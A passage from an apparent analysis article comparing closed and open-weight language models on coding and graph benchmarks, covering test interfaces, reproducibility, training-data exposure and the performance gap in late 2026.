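| GPT-6 Luna | Closed | 6.8 | $0.01 |
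| MiniMax-M2.7 | Open-weight | 4.5 | $0.18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Open-weight | 4.4 | $0.06 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | Open-weight | 4.1 | no published price |

The closed models ran in their makers' software, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with the built-in tools switched off. Both programs set their own reply limits and shorten long conversations automatically. The open-weight models ran through a plain chat connection that capped each reply at 32,768 tokens and deleted the oldest messages when the conversation grew too long. This can remove an agent's record of the edits it has already tried. Qwen3.8-27B generated about 234,000 tokens per run, ten times as many as GPT-6.1 Sol, so it was particularly likely to lose its early messages.

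Moreira and Lumburovska acknowledge that each score describes a model together with its interface, but they argue that a shortage of attempts doesn't explain the open-weight models' low scores. These models sent 71 to 91 replies per run on average, at least as many as most of the strongest closed models. MiniMax-M2.7 changed the small model in 98% of its runs, and 84% of its edits scored zero. This is good evidence that the open-weight models had enough turns, but it doesn't show how well they would have done with a better record of their earlier work. Running one open-weight model in Codex, or GPT-6.1 Sol through the plain connection, would measure that directly.

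Some of the conditions worked against the closed models. Safety filters stopped 28 of Claude Haiku 5.5's 168 runs, and each counted as zero. If those runs were excluded, its score would be 10.7.

The choice of models probably matters more than either of these. Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion parameters, and the comparison included none of the larger open-weight models of late 2026, such as Kimi K3 or Qwen3.8-Max. The fairest reading of the table is that small models did badly whether closed or open-weight, since Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna scored about the same as Qwen. A low price per token can also mislead, as Qwen wrote so much that its run cost more than GPT-6.1 Sol's.

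### Repeating a test later

The maker of a closed model can change or withdraw it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Sonnet in 2025, so nobody outside the company can run it on the GraphEval36K problems again. A second run might have explained its two very different scores on path finding. The only way left to explain them is to examine the original programs, if Wu and colleagues kept them.

Anyone who saved a copy of Mixtral 8x7B or Llama 3 can still run it. But to repeat a published result exactly, a researcher also needs to know the model version, number format, software, prompt and limits. Moreira and Lumburovska give several of these details. They ran their open-weight models themselves, using vLLM on one to four Nvidia H100 processors.

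The programs a model wrote are the most useful thing to publish, whether the model is closed or open-weight. Another team could then correct a faulty answer key or add harder test graphs and regrade every program without access to the models. Testing a new problem or prompt would still require a working model.

### Knowing what the models have seen

A tester often can't tell which models have already seen a problem. Downloading a model doesn't help much, because its parameters don't list its training texts. A training cutoff date would at least show which problems are too new for the model to have seen. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of ways to improve the code that models write, reports that none of the companies behind the seven leading open-weight models it tested gives such a date. The review therefore measured basic coding skill only on Codeforces contests held after 1 July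 2026.

GraphEval36K has no such protection. DeepSeek-V3 came out at least six months after GPT-4o, so solutions to the benchmark's problems had more time to spread online. DeepSeek-V3's lead on undirected graphs could reflect better programming, more exposure to the answers, or both. A test on problems newer than both models would have separated these explanations.

Recent training data can also be a legitimate advantage. *Benchmarking API Drift in LLM-Generated Quantum Code Across Successive SDK Versions* (2026) tested whether models could write programs for three versions of a quantum-computing library. Six closed models succeeded 53.9% of the time on average across the versions, and ten open-weight models 31.4%. On version 2.0, the strongest closed models scored between 63% and 85%, and no open-weight model scored above 50%. On version 1.3, where most models scored poorly, the closed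 Grok 4.20 scored 51% and the open-weight Kimi K2 scored 42%. A model can fail such a test, or a graph test that relies on NetworkX, because it has learned the wrong version of a function, even if its algorithm is sound.

### The gap in late 2026

The best closed models score higher than open-weight models on most current coding tests, by margins that vary with the task. None of the tests in this part is a graph test, although the Codeforces contests include some graph problems.

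*React-ing to Grace Hopper 200* (April 2026) reported that open-weight models had nearly caught up with closed models on SWE-bench, a software benchmark. MiniMax M2.5 scored 80.2% on one version, within a point of the best closed model. On a harder version, GLM-5.1 scored 58.4%, beating both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. But all of these scores came from the models' developers. *Vibe Coding* (August 2026), a review, found that models generally score lower when outsiders run the tests. It put the accuracy gap between open and closed models at 14 percentage points and found that closed models cost more than 20 times as much. It judged that the accuracy gap was closing faster than the price gap.

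*An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning* (2026) tested whether models understand what existing programs do. It used the F1 score, which penalizes both wrong and missed answers.

| Model | Access | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | Closed | 72.9 |
| Claude Sonnet | Closed | 64.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open-weight | 62.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 60.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Closed | 56.5 |
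| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Open-weight | 46.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 31.8 |

The best closed model scored almost 11 points higher than the best open-weight model, but scores among the closed models varied by 41 points. Whether a model was closed or open-weight was therefore a poor predictor of its score.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (October 2026) is the most relevant recent comparison because it used new contest problems and included much larger open-weight models than the weight-space test did. One of the two closed models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, solved 69.8% of the problems at the first attempt, and the other solved 66.8%. The seven leading open-weight models, including Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max, solved between 41.1% and 61.9%, so the best closed model was about 8 percentage points ahead of the best open-weight one. Older open-weight models in the same study solved only 22%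 to 28%.

All seven ran on one hosting service, Fireworks, which removes differences between hosts but means the results describe Fireworks' versions of the models. The closed models also led on every measure of code security. On one that required a program to both work and be secure, they scored 73% to 75%, while the leading open-weight models scored 57% to 69%.

We can't infer the size of a lead on graph problems from an 8-point lead on contest problems. When the program reads the graph from a file, several open-weight models in GraphGym already solve about 86% of the tasks for which a graph exists, so a stronger model has little room to pull ahead. A harder set of graph problems might show a clear gap between GPT-6.1 Sol and Kimi K3, but neither model appears in GraphEval36K, GraphGym or GABench.
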